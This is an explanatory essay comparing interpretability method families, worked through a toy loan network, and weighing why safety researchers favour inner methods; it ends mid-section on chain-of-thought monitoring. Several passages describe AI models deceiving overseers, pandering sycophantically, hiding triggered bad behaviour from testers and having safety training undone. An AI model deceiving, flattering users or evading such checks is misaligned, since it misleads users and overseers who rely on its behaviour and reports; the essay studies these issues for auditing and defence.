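# Inner, black-box, adversarial, input-attribution and neurosymbolic interpretability, and the case for putting inner methods first in AI safety

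## The five families of interpretability methods and what separates them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that describes what an AI system computes in terms people can understand. It is needed because developers train neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers, chatbots and most other current AI, instead of programming their behaviour directly. Developers choose a design and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs look right on examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Developers usually check the result by scoring it on test cases kept out of training. But two networks can give the same answer on every test case even if one uses a rule that holds generally and the other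 uses a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) define an interpretability method as any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms a person can understand. Their survey of more than 300 works focuses on inner methods, which explain a network's internal parts, and sets aside four other families: black-box, adversarial, input attribution and neurosymbolic methods. They chose inner methods because of the interest these attract and because they seem well suited to a few jobs, such as editing a network by hand. They did not claim that inner methods are worth more for safety, but many AI safety researchers do put them first. Judging that preference requires knowing what each family needs and what it produces.

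### A network small enough to read in full

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. ReLU, a common choice, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations vary with the input.

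Two such neurons are enough for a working example. Suppose a bank decides on loans with a tiny network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1: income i (1 if high), debt d (1 if heavy) and postcode p (1 if the applicant lives in a particular district). The network computes:

```
h1    = ReLU(i − d − 0.5)
h2    = ReLU(i + p − 1.5)
score = h1 − 4·h2
```

The bank approves the loan if the score is above 0. There are only eight possible applicants:

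| Income i | Debt d | Postcode p | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | refuse |

Only (1,0,0), the applicant with high income, no heavy debt and an address outside the district, gets a loan. The applicant (1,0,1) has the same finances but is refused because her postcode is in the district. Her h1 is also 0.5, but her h2 is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and subtracting four times that leaves a score of −1.5. The postcode never changes the decision for the other six applicants, so a test set without anyone like her would not reveal the problem.

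The remaining term, the gradient, is the rate at which an output changes when one number (a weight, an activation or an input) changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. During training, software computes the gradient of an error measure with respect to every weight and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Interpretability researchers use the same calculation for other purposes. A gradient describes only small changes, and a neuron whose sum is below zero contributes nothing to it, even if a larger change would switch that neuron on.

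Each neuron in the loan network has a plain meaning. The activation of h1 is positive for high income without heavy debt, and that of h2 is positive for high income inside the district. Large networks usually have many neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity. Researchers therefore often look for features instead, which are properties of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of many neurons' activations.

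### The families, one by one

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. Someone who submits all eight applicants and records the answers has used a black-box method and knows every decision this network can make. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so researchers test a sample, such as benchmark questions or pairs of prompts that differ in one word. Barez and colleagues call these behavioural methods and say they are fast and low-cost, since they require only running the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers.

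An adversarial method searches for inputs, rather than sampling them, to find ones that make the model fail or respond unusually strongly. The researcher then uses these inputs to infer what the model learned in training. On the loan network, one might search for two applicants who differ only in postcode and get different decisions. The only such pair is (1,0,0) and (1,0,1). Räuker and colleagues cite several works that use adversarial examples as interpretability tools, including methods for finding trojans, which are hidden triggers that somebody has planted in a model. Adversarial methods overlap with black-box testing. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs, is a kind of search, but Barez and colleagues classify it as behavioural evaluation.

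Input attribution takes one input and one output and scores each part of the input by its contribution. For the refusal of (1,0,1), it would return one score each for income, debt and postcode. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this narrow problem from explanation in general, which may also use examples, counterfactuals or rules. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many ways of computing the scores by technique. Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square and measures how much the prediction changes. SHAP estimates the average effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near the input and uses the coefficients as scores. A saliency map can be computed directly from the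 gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.

A neurosymbolic method either builds a model by joining explicit concepts, rules or programs to learned parts, or translates a trained network into that explicit form. The loan network, for example, translates without loss into the rule "approve if income is high, debt is not heavy and the postcode is 0". Barez and colleagues describe how, in the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. A finite-state automaton moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules, so a person can draw it as a diagram.

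Inner methods explain the network's own parts. For the loan network, an inner method would produce statements such as "h2 is positive for high income inside the district" and "the weight of −4 turns that activation into a refusal". The rule in the previous paragraph gives the right decision for every applicant, but it contains neither h2 nor the −4, so someone who wanted to repair the network by changing a single number could not tell from the rule which one to change.

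Four questions separate the families: what access the method needs, what it explains, whether it works during or after training, and what it returns.

| Family | Access it needs | What it explains | During or after training | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | The whole model's behaviour on the inputs tried | After | Scores, answers and patterns in them |
| Adversarial | Inputs and outputs at least; many searches also use gradients | The whole model's weaknesses and what it responds to | Mostly after | Inputs that cause failure or a strong response |
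| Input attribution | Inputs and outputs (occlusion, LIME, SHAP) or gradients (saliency maps) | One output, by way of its input | After | A score for each part of the input |
| Neurosymbolic | Control of training to build a model; outputs or internals to translate one | The whole model, or a large part of it | During when building, after when translating | Concepts, rules, a program or a formula |
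| Inner | Weights, activations or gradients | A component: weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations | Either | A description of what the component does or carries |

### White-box access is a different thing from an inner method

Inner methods need white-box access, which means being able to read or change a model's weights, activations or gradients, but some methods with this access are not inner methods. Gradient saliency is the clearest example. It computes how sensitive an output is to each pixel by working backwards through every layer, using the weights along the way, and produces a map of the picture. Barez and colleagues point out that the map can highlight an influential region without revealing how the model represents those pixels or uses them from layer to layer. Räuker and colleagues count gradient attribution as an inner method when it scores neurons, but not when it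 scores inputs.

Other techniques also appear in more than one family. Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to input features, to training examples and to components uses the same techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation), and that the three differ mainly in what they score. A researcher can grey out a patch of an image, retrain a model without one training example, or remove a single neuron. Each time, the researcher removes something and measures the change. Only removing the neuron is an inner method. Removing a training example belongs to none of the five families, because it explains an output by the model's history. Similarly, a search for inputs that make the whole model fail is adversarial, while a search for inputs that excite one neuron is feature synthesis, which Räuker and colleagues list among the methods for neurons.

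Terms for access also vary between authors. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of internals, such as hidden activations or the probabilities behind an output) and white-box access (activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further). In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, white-box access also includes the training data, and grey-box access includes the logs and prompts of a deployed system but none of the model's internals. Grey-box access may therefore include activations under the first definition but not under the second. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) puts code, documentation and data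 in a separate category called outside-the-box access.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations are done with black-box access. An outside evaluator with only that access cannot use inner methods and must choose among black-box methods, adversarial searches that run on queries alone, and attribution by methods like LIME.

### What inner methods take apart

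Räuker and colleagues divide inner methods by the part of the network that they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations.

Their example for weights is masking. A researcher takes a trained classifier and learns a mask that switches off as many weights as possible while maintaining performance on one kind of data. The remaining weights are the ones needed for that subtask. In the loan network, a single weight, the −4, produces the refusal of (1,0,1).

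The simplest way to study a neuron is ablation, which means removing it and seeing what changes. If a neuron in an image classifier detects dogs, the classifier should get worse at recognizing dogs without it. This gives causal evidence, though Räuker and colleagues warn that the effect can depend on context and on which other neurons the researcher has disturbed.

A circuit is a subnetwork that carries out an identifiable part of a computation. The best-known example comes from transformers, the design behind today's language models, which process text as a sequence of small pieces called tokens. Transformers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. After the sequence A B C A B, a model that detects the repetition should predict C. Barez and colleagues recount how two kinds of head produce this prediction together in a small two-layer transformer. One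 kind adds to each position information about the previous token, so the position of C now contains information about B. The other kind, the induction head, uses the current token, B, to find that position and predict C.

Representations are the patterns of activation across a whole layer, such as the pair (h1, h2). A standard tool for studying them is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also fail because it is too simple to detect information that is there.

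This last weakness is why "inner" and "mechanistic" are not synonyms. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for analyses that examine a model's internals and also support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone does not meet that standard, but it becomes part of a mechanistic analysis once the researcher changes the activations along the direction it found and observes the effect.

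### During training or after it

Räuker and colleagues also separate intrinsic methods, which train a model to be easier to study, from post hoc methods, which interpret a model after training. Ablation, circuit analysis and probing are post hoc. A recent intrinsic method, described by Barez and colleagues, is the weight-sparse transformer of Gao and colleagues. After each training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer weights as training goes on, and in the sparsest versions fewer than 1% remain. This makes the circuits for particular tasks much smaller. It also makes the model perform worse, though larger sparse models recover some of the loss, and the method still has trouble beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

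Intrinsic methods can make a model easier to read without making it fully readable. SoLU, a 2022 design, made the neurons in a layer compete so that each would specialise. More neurons came to represent a single concept, but the suppressed neurons still carried weak mixtures of concepts, which a later rescaling step could amplify.

An intrinsic method also needs the cooperation of whoever trains the model. In *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey of interpretation methods for language-model safety, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) exclude methods that require major architectural changes because they consider them hard to integrate in practice.

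"Post hoc" also has a narrower use that can mislead. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, contrast "post-hoc" methods such as LIME and SHAP with "mechanistic" ones such as circuit analysis and activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation with one from another input. Under the 2022 survey's definition, circuit analysis is also post hoc. When Sengupta and colleagues criticise post hoc explanations as correlational and open to manipulation, they are mostly criticising input attribution, and the criticism does not apply to every method that starts from a trained model.

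### Cases on the border

Some methods fit more than one family. How we classify them affects any verdict on inner methods, because a broad definition credits inner methods with results that could also be credited to other families.

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs built to fool it, usually to make it more robust. Räuker and colleagues' survey counts it as an intrinsic inner method for representations because adversarially trained image classifiers are easier to interpret in several respects. For example, feature synthesis works better on their neurons. The classification is defensible but stretches the term "interpretability method", because adversarial training only produces a model, and someone still has to apply another method to explain it.

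Concept bottleneck models are hard to assign to one family. One part of the network predicts concepts that people chose beforehand, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and another part computes the answer from them. Räuker and colleagues treat the bottleneck as an intrinsic inner method, since it ties internal units to concepts. Barez and colleagues place it among concept-based approaches, a middle ground, and contrast it with designs like the weight-sparse transformer, which constrain a network's structure without specifying its concepts. Since people fix the concepts in advance and learned parts surround them, the bottleneck fits the neurosymbolic family at least as well. A loan network that had to pass everything through the single concept "high income without heavy debt" would treat (1,0,0) and (1,0,1) alike, provided no information about the postcode leaked through with it.

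The same survey lists one translation method under circuits, even though the method distils a network into a symbolic output, a sparse graph of causes and effects among concepts. The method is inner if classified by what it explains, but neurosymbolic if classified by what it returns.

Räuker and colleagues list self-explaining models under representations, arguing that one could study another person's brain to understand their reasoning, but asking is usually more effective. Some of these models explain themselves by construction. A prototype classifier, for instance, labels an image by its similarity to stored examples, so "this input resembles these" describes how it reached its output. Asking a language model for its reasons, however, requires only inputs and outputs, which makes it a black-box method in terms of access. Lee and colleagues put such self-explanations in their own category,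 separate from work on internals.

How faithful a model's self-explanation is, meaning how closely it matches the computation that produced the output, is an open question each time. Barez and colleagues describe models that give a memorized answer followed by a chain of plausible reasons, and models whose explanations change when the question is reworded. They recommend testing explanations with interventions. If a model attributes its answer to some feature, removing that feature should change the answer. They also describe explainer models, which other researchers train on a target model's activations to put the activations' contents into words. The output can look just like a self-explanation, but the explainer works from the activations, so it is an inner method.

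## Why many safety researchers put inner methods first

Räuker and colleagues focus their 2022 survey on inner methods because these methods attract great interest and are "well-equipped for certain goals". These goals are guiding manual modifications of a network, reverse engineering the solutions it has learned, and detecting latent knowledge, which is knowledge a model has but does not reveal in its behaviour. They say the other four families are no less valuable for building safer AI, because many of those methods have major advantages and a diverse toolbox is important.

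The interest in inner methods is a good reason to write a survey, since there is more work to organise and more people want to read about it. But it is little evidence that the methods work, because it could come from good results, funding or a few influential papers. Räuker and colleagues did not treat it as a sign of success. They call the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive" and complain that few of its methods are competitive in real applications. The case for putting inner methods first therefore has to rest on the three goals and on the more general argument about evaluation at the start of their survey.

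### Editing, reverse engineering and latent knowledge

The argument about manual edits has three premises:

1. To edit a network by hand, someone must choose which of its numbers to change.
2. Inputs and outputs do not reveal which numbers produce a given behaviour.
3. A description of what the parts do can reveal this.

People who edit a network by hand need an inner method. In the loan network, anyone who knows that the weight of −4 causes the refusal of (1,0,1) can set that weight to 0. The score then equals h1, the applicant gets her loan, and the other seven decisions stay the same.

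But developers do not have to edit by hand. They can also train the network on the case it got wrong, and then the gradient chooses the numbers. One training step that raises the score of (1,0,1), with a step size of 0.05, changes seven of the eight numbers in the formulas:

```
h1    = ReLU(1.05·i − d − 0.45)
h2    = ReLU(0.8·i + 0.8·p − 1.7)
score = 1.025·h1 − 3.975·h2
```

This network makes the same eight decisions as the hand-edited one, and nobody had to understand h2 to train it. Training requires white-box access but is not an inner method.

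The two repairs still differ. In the retrained network, h2 is only just switched off for applicants with high income inside the district, and it still has its large negative weight. If later training moved the constant in h2 from −1.7 to −1.4, the refusal would come back, while the same change in the hand-edited network would have no effect. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) similarly argue, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that training large models on problem cases can leave the underlying fault in place. Other researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of language models with a small number of harmful examples. So there is a case for edits that go to the source of a problem, but it takes experiments to show whether people can make such edits in a large network and whether they work better than ordinary training.

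The argument for reverse engineering starts from the fact that many procedures can produce the same outputs. A network's parts determine which procedure it follows, so anyone who wants to know the procedure has to study the parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved problems, gives a standard example. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 10 + 5 = 3. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. A small transformer learned to do it with a Fourier transform, a technique that represents numbers by waves, and researchers understood this only afterwards. Both procedures give the same correct answers, so researchers can't tell from the answers alone which one the network uses.

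How much this matters for safety depends on whether the procedures ever disagree. If they do, a tester who has thought of both can try an input where they differ and see which one the model follows. If they always agree, which one the model uses doesn't affect what it does now, but it can affect what happens after further training, as with the two repaired loan networks. Räuker and colleagues also discuss what they call "microscope AI", which means studying a model to learn about its subject, especially when the model outperforms people. For that use, the procedure is valuable in itself.

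Latent knowledge seems to make the strongest case for inner methods, because the conclusion follows almost from the definition. If a model knows something but gives no sign of it, watching its behaviour will not reveal that knowledge, but something in its weights or activations must carry the information. Räuker and colleagues give the example of a language model that repeats the misconception that bats are blind while "knowing" that this is false. They are concerned because hidden knowledge could lead to deception, which they define as passing on false or incomplete information despite being able to pass on the truth.

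The definition rules out less than it seems to. Räuker and colleagues write that nobody can determine latent knowledge from a model's "deployment behavior alone", but testers can do much more than watch a deployed model. They can ask about bats in a different context, where the model may answer correctly. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a small set of examples, which Casper and colleagues recommend for finding harmful abilities that developers tried to remove. Neither approach involves describing the model's internals. According to Räuker and colleagues, inner methods also face two difficulties here. A model's concepts may not match human ones, so someone has to translate between them, and it is unclear how far people can interpret a system that is much better than they are at the task.

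### Test sets find what their authors thought to test

The more general argument is that interpretability allows open-ended evaluation, in which people study a model without deciding in advance which flaw to look for. Räuker and colleagues consider this one of its most important advantages. They point out that any evaluation short of deployment only approximates how a system will perform in use. A test set can miss a harmful bias or a shortcut, and a model often scores higher because it has one.

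Testing every possible input quickly becomes impractical as the number of input variables grows. Eight queries cover every combination of the loan network's three binary inputs, but with 30 such inputs there are 2^30 possible applicants, or about a billion. At a thousand queries per second, testing them all would take about twelve days. With 60 inputs, it would take more than 36 million years. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary can receive about 10^47 different ten-token prompts.

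Reading the network can take much less work than querying it. If an inspector looks at a 60-input version of the loan network and finds that every weight from the postcode is zero, she knows without making any queries that the postcode never affects a decision. More generally, Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries to a black box cannot guarantee anything without further assumptions. Queries can reveal a failure, but understanding the computation could provide evidence that there is none.

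*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper, calculates a limit on how likely black-box testing is to find rare bad behavior. If a model behaves badly on a fraction ε of inputs and an evaluator tries m of them, the chance of hitting a bad one is at most m × ε. For a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs, 100,000 queries give at most a 10% chance of finding it, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6 million random queries. The bound still holds even if the evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers. If the trigger depends on secret information, an evaluator with realistic computing power cannot tell the safe model from the unsafe one with any number of queries.

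Still, the argument favours inner methods less clearly than it first appears. Räuker and colleagues say that interpretability in general is open-ended, and they suggest that synthesising adversarial examples may be a particularly general way to discover new failures. They also warn that any interpretability method that relies on a dataset can only describe the model's behaviour on that kind of data. Someone who explains a neuron by looking at the images that excite it may be missing the image that would have changed the explanation, just as a test set may be missing the input that would have revealed a failure.

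### Later versions of the case

The most ambitious later version of the argument is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It traces many of the risks of AI to the fact that nobody can see why a model does what it does. Developers cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour, and they discover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying them. Seeing inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. Amodei accepts that testers can learn something about deception by talking to a model, but compares this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

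Amodei adds a reason that is not among the survey's three goals. He wants interpretability to serve as a test set for alignment, meaning a check that plays no part in training. Training may reward a model for appearing to share its developers' aims, which would make good behaviour weak evidence that it does. He therefore advises developers not to train production models on the outputs of interpretability tools or consult the tools too often when adjusting the training. Developers can also keep a set of behavioural questions out of training, but training shapes behaviour directly and activations only indirectly, so an internal check is plausibly more independent as long as developers follow his advice.

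His goal, which he does not claim to have reached, is a "brain scan" that is highly likely to detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He writes that there is still a gap between theory and practical value. He bets strongly that reliable diagnosis will be possible within five to ten years, and gives 2027 as Anthropic's target for tools that can reliably detect most problems in a model. He also says that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. The essay is best read as an argument for investing in inner methods, because most of the progress he predicts had not yet happened.

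Casper and colleagues make a more limited case, that outside auditors need white-box access. They list three uses for it: stronger attacks, interpretation and fine-tuning. Only interpretation can involve an inner method. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, for instance, by using gradients to attack an open model and then trying the same prompts on the closed ones. So Casper and colleagues could be right even if inner methods turned out to add little.

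Casper and colleagues illustrate what interpretation adds with an audit for sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. An auditor with black-box access can compare a chatbot's answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. With white-box access, she can also train a probe on the model's internal representations. If the probe cannot distinguish the two kinds of user, they argue, this is stronger evidence that the model will not pander to them than any sample of answers. The reasoning is sound, but the probe is unlikely to fail. A capable language model probably represents what a user has just said about their politics, whether or not this affects its answers, so the auditor would learn little about sycophancy from a probe that succeeds.

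Some auditors and audit researchers think outputs matter most. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), an algorithm auditor rejects all five limitations that Casper and colleagues list. The auditor argues that audits should determine whether something is going wrong, that engineers should find out where, and that an auditor who also did the repairs would have a conflict of interest. To address strange inputs that nobody thought to test, the auditor uses all available historical data and looks at how the system treated actual people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in auditing, also treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because its results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice.

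This is a good answer for a lending system with years of records. If many people like (1,0,1) have applied, the refusals will show up in the data and nobody needs to know about h2. It is weaker for a new model with no history, or for a failure that is rare or deliberately triggered. Safety researchers worry mostly about those cases, which helps explain why they and the auditor disagree.

Sharkey and colleagues add an argument from comparative advantage. They observe that most machine learning research already aims to control what models do, while interpretability is perhaps the only area aimed at understanding the mechanisms behind it. They conclude that interpretability researchers should concentrate on auditing, debugging and monitoring. This moves manual editing down the survey's list of goals, because editing is a form of control and has to compete with other ways of controlling a model,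 including ordinary training.

They also describe the most complete form of success, which they call "enumerative safety". If researchers could list every component of a network and saw that none had anything to do with bioweapons, they could predict that the model probably can't explain how to make one. A rough description of each component might be enough, but the list would have to be complete. Monitoring requires less. If a tool reacts both when a model recognises deception in a text and when the model is itself deceptive, it would raise false alarms but could still catch the deception.

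### From what the internals contain to what the tools find

All of these arguments start from the claim that a model's procedure is in its parts and that its latent knowledge must be somewhere in its weights or activations. Existing tools may still be unable to find it there. Even if only the internals could reveal something, showing that today's inner methods reveal it requires at least two further premises. The tools must read the internals correctly, and they must find something that simpler methods would have missed. Each premise needs a different experiment to test it.

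| Goal | What still has to be true | Experiments that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual edits | People can locate the source of a behaviour, and changing it there works better than retraining | Edits at the located place compared with edits elsewhere and with ordinary training, counting side effects |
| Reverse engineering | The description matches the procedure and holds for inputs that nobody studied | Attempts to recover an algorithm that is already known, and predictions on new inputs |
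| Latent knowledge | A tool detects the knowledge, and questioning or fine-tuning would have missed it | Models with a planted secret, examined with and without inner methods |
| Open-ended evaluation | Inspection turns up flaws that nobody was looking for | Audits in which the investigators do not know which flaw others have planted |

We already have some reason to doubt the premise about edits. Researchers have found flaws in ROME, a technique for editing facts in a language model, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude from this work that the field has not yet identified the right components to change.

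In the theoretical paper on black-box limits, the advantage of white-box access over black-box testing also depends on having a probe that works. The paper gives a bound of 18/(γ²·ε²) on the number of samples an evaluator with white-box access needs to estimate a model's risk, where ε is now the error the evaluator will accept and γ is the quality of the probe. With ε at 0.05 and γ at 0.5, the bound is 28,800 samples. It rises to 720,000 if γ drops to 0.1, and the formula gives no bound if γ is zero.

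In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability could fix known faults, detect faulty reasoning behind correct answers and predict failures. But this requires claims about a model's internals that others can test and reproduce, and that predict what the model will do. They think many current interpretations fall short of this. Intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours, the same intervention works on one input and fails on a similar one, and several features can seem to cause the same behaviour.

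They illustrate the difficulty with a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that researchers find a neuron whose activation makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession and is biased, or it might respond to men, in which case it passes on information about gender. The training data fit both readings, and only a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor could distinguish them. Researchers who can see the neuron therefore still have to think of the right input, which is the weakness that open-ended study was supposed to avoid.

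Lee, Liu and colleagues cite a similar case in a real model. The work used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. A feature connected with refusing requests, found with chat-formatted text, failed to generalise when the same model received ordinary web text.

According to the abstract of *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026), regulators need an understanding of model internals because behavioural testing alone cannot give them the guarantees they ask for. The abstract also lists eight requirements for such audits, and current methods fail two critical ones: locating circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully into the concepts of a field such as medicine or law, with an estimate of how much the explanation covers. Barez and colleagues likewise argue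 that red-teaming and training on human feedback are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They add that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for such failures. In these works, the limits of behavioural testing are a reason to want better inner methods, but not evidence that existing ones are adequate.

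### Potts's replies to the sceptics

Some people doubt that inner methods will improve, or that better ones would matter. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, answers them in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which he wrote for a meeting of academic and industry researchers.

Some sceptics think large networks are too complex for anyone to understand. He replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. The comparison is fair with respect to access, since a researcher can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. But it does not show that the explanations will be short enough to use, which is part of what the sceptics doubt.

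Others see AI as engineering and think results matter more than analysis. Potts answers that structural engineers need models of wind shear and epidemiologists need genetics, and that deep causal theories eventually lead to new techniques. He also disputes the claim that interpretability has never improved a model. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model.

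A related objection draws on Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple systems trained at larger scale tend to beat systems that people have customised with their own knowledge. Potts denies that interpretability has to lead to customised systems. Researchers who studied how transformers represent the positions of words found better ways to encode them, which scale well and helped make today's long inputs possible. He concedes that this was interpretability only "in a broad sense", and he also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave. His examples are good evidence that studying models is useful, but only some of them are successes for inner methods.

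On safety, he largely agrees with the sceptics. To him, gains so far seem to have come mostly from behavioural evaluations, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). As far as is publicly known, analysis of the model's circuits or activations played no part.

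Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would pay large, diverse teams of people and AIs to do a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing. He would rely on those teams for his main risk assessments in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as models take on higher-stakes work in more adversarial situations.

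## The case for studying behaviour from outside: questioning a model and searching for its failures

The adversarial testing that Potts would pay for does not require anyone to understand the inside of a network, which is the main attraction of black-box methods. Asking a model a question and reading the answer takes the same work whether the model has a dozen weights or a trillion, and an auditor does not need access to those weights. When a developer releases a version with a different design, the auditor can ask it the same questions the next day, while a researcher who had mapped the old version's circuits may have to start again.

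Black-box methods also measure the behaviour people care about. A refused loan harms the applicant whatever happened in h2. A neuron that represents postcodes is harmless if no decision depends on it, so researchers who use inner methods need behavioural tests to learn whether a finding about a network's parts matters.

It is less obvious that outputs can explain a model. An interpretability method has to describe a computation in terms people understand, and a benchmark score of 87% doesn't do that. Black-box methods count as interpretability, and not just testing, only if someone can use a model's answers to describe what the model is doing.

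### From answers to an explanation

Suppose the bank replaces its loan network with a language model that reads application letters, and the model has also learned to penalise high-income applicants for living in the district. An auditor can send the model letters but cannot see its weights.

She might begin by showing the model a letter it refused and asking which details counted against the applicant. Asking takes little effort, and the reply may include something she had not thought of. She should treat it as a hypothesis, though, since self-explanations are not always faithful. She can partly test it by rewording the question and by asking several separate copies of the model, which cannot coordinate their answers. If one copy cites the applicant's savings and another cites her short employment, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because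 copies of one model share the same tendencies.

In a counterfactual edit, the auditor changes one detail in a letter and compares the model's decisions, so she doesn't have to rely on the model's own account of them. Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so she runs each version many times. If the model approves the letter in 80 of 100 runs with a postcode outside the district and in 55 of 100 with one inside it, the difference is 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. She would then try other postcodes from both areas, in case the model was reacting to an odd string of characters and not to the place.

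On the original loan network, every single change to the approved applicant (1,0,0) flips the decision:

| Change to (1,0,0) | New applicant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income becomes low | (0,0,0) | refuse |
| Debt becomes heavy | (1,1,0) | refuse |
| Address moves into the district | (1,0,1) | refuse |

The change of address exposes the postcode rule, but all three refusals look the same, so the outputs don't show that the rule is a fault. The auditor has to know already that lenders may consider income and debt but should not consider the district. Her starting point also matters, because from (0,0,0) changing the postcode alone would have made no difference. She would have had to change income as well to detect the rule. A letter with 30 details allows 30 single edits but 435 pairs of edits.

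Some interfaces also let the auditor write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then completes. She might begin with "The detail that counted most against this applicant was". A language model chooses each word based on all the text so far, including words that somebody else wrote, so this opening makes a specific answer more likely than general remarks about credit. But the opening may also create the answer, because a model will finish the sentence "What I have been hiding is" whether or not it has been hiding anything. The auditor therefore needs controls, such as using the same opening after a letter from outside the district or with a model that she knows has no such rule.

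An investigator agent automates all of this. It is a second language model that can send prompts to the first one, and it works in a loop:

1. It reads a description of the target model and some sample letters with their decisions.
2. It writes down several hypotheses, such as "the model refuses short letters" and "the model refuses people from the district".
3. It writes letters for which the hypotheses predict different decisions, for instance a long letter from the district.
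4. It sends these letters and drops the hypotheses that predicted wrongly.
5. It repeats this with narrower hypotheses, then reports the survivor along with the letters that decided the matter.

The result might be "the model approves people with high income and no heavy debt unless they live in the district". Anyone can understand this description of the computation and test it by predicting the model's decisions on new letters. But the agent tests only the hypotheses it comes up with, and a language model wrote the report, so a person should rerun the model on the deciding letters before relying on it. Developers sometimes also give such agents tools for reading activations. An agent with those tools is no longer a black-box method, so its successes are not evidence for black-box methods alone.

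### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps give an auditor more to examine than the decision alone. According to Fortune (2026), companies use chain-of-thought monitoring as one way to make sure that AI agents are not taking unintended or unauthorised actions.

One reason to expect a chain of thought to be more informative than an answer to "why did you do that?" is that the model writes it before its final answer, so it can help produce that answer. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a task needs more sequential steps than that allows, the model has to write down some intermediate results and read them back, so the chain of thought serves as working memory on hard tasks. On easy tasks, the model can reach its answer without the chain of thought,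 which may have little to do with that answer.

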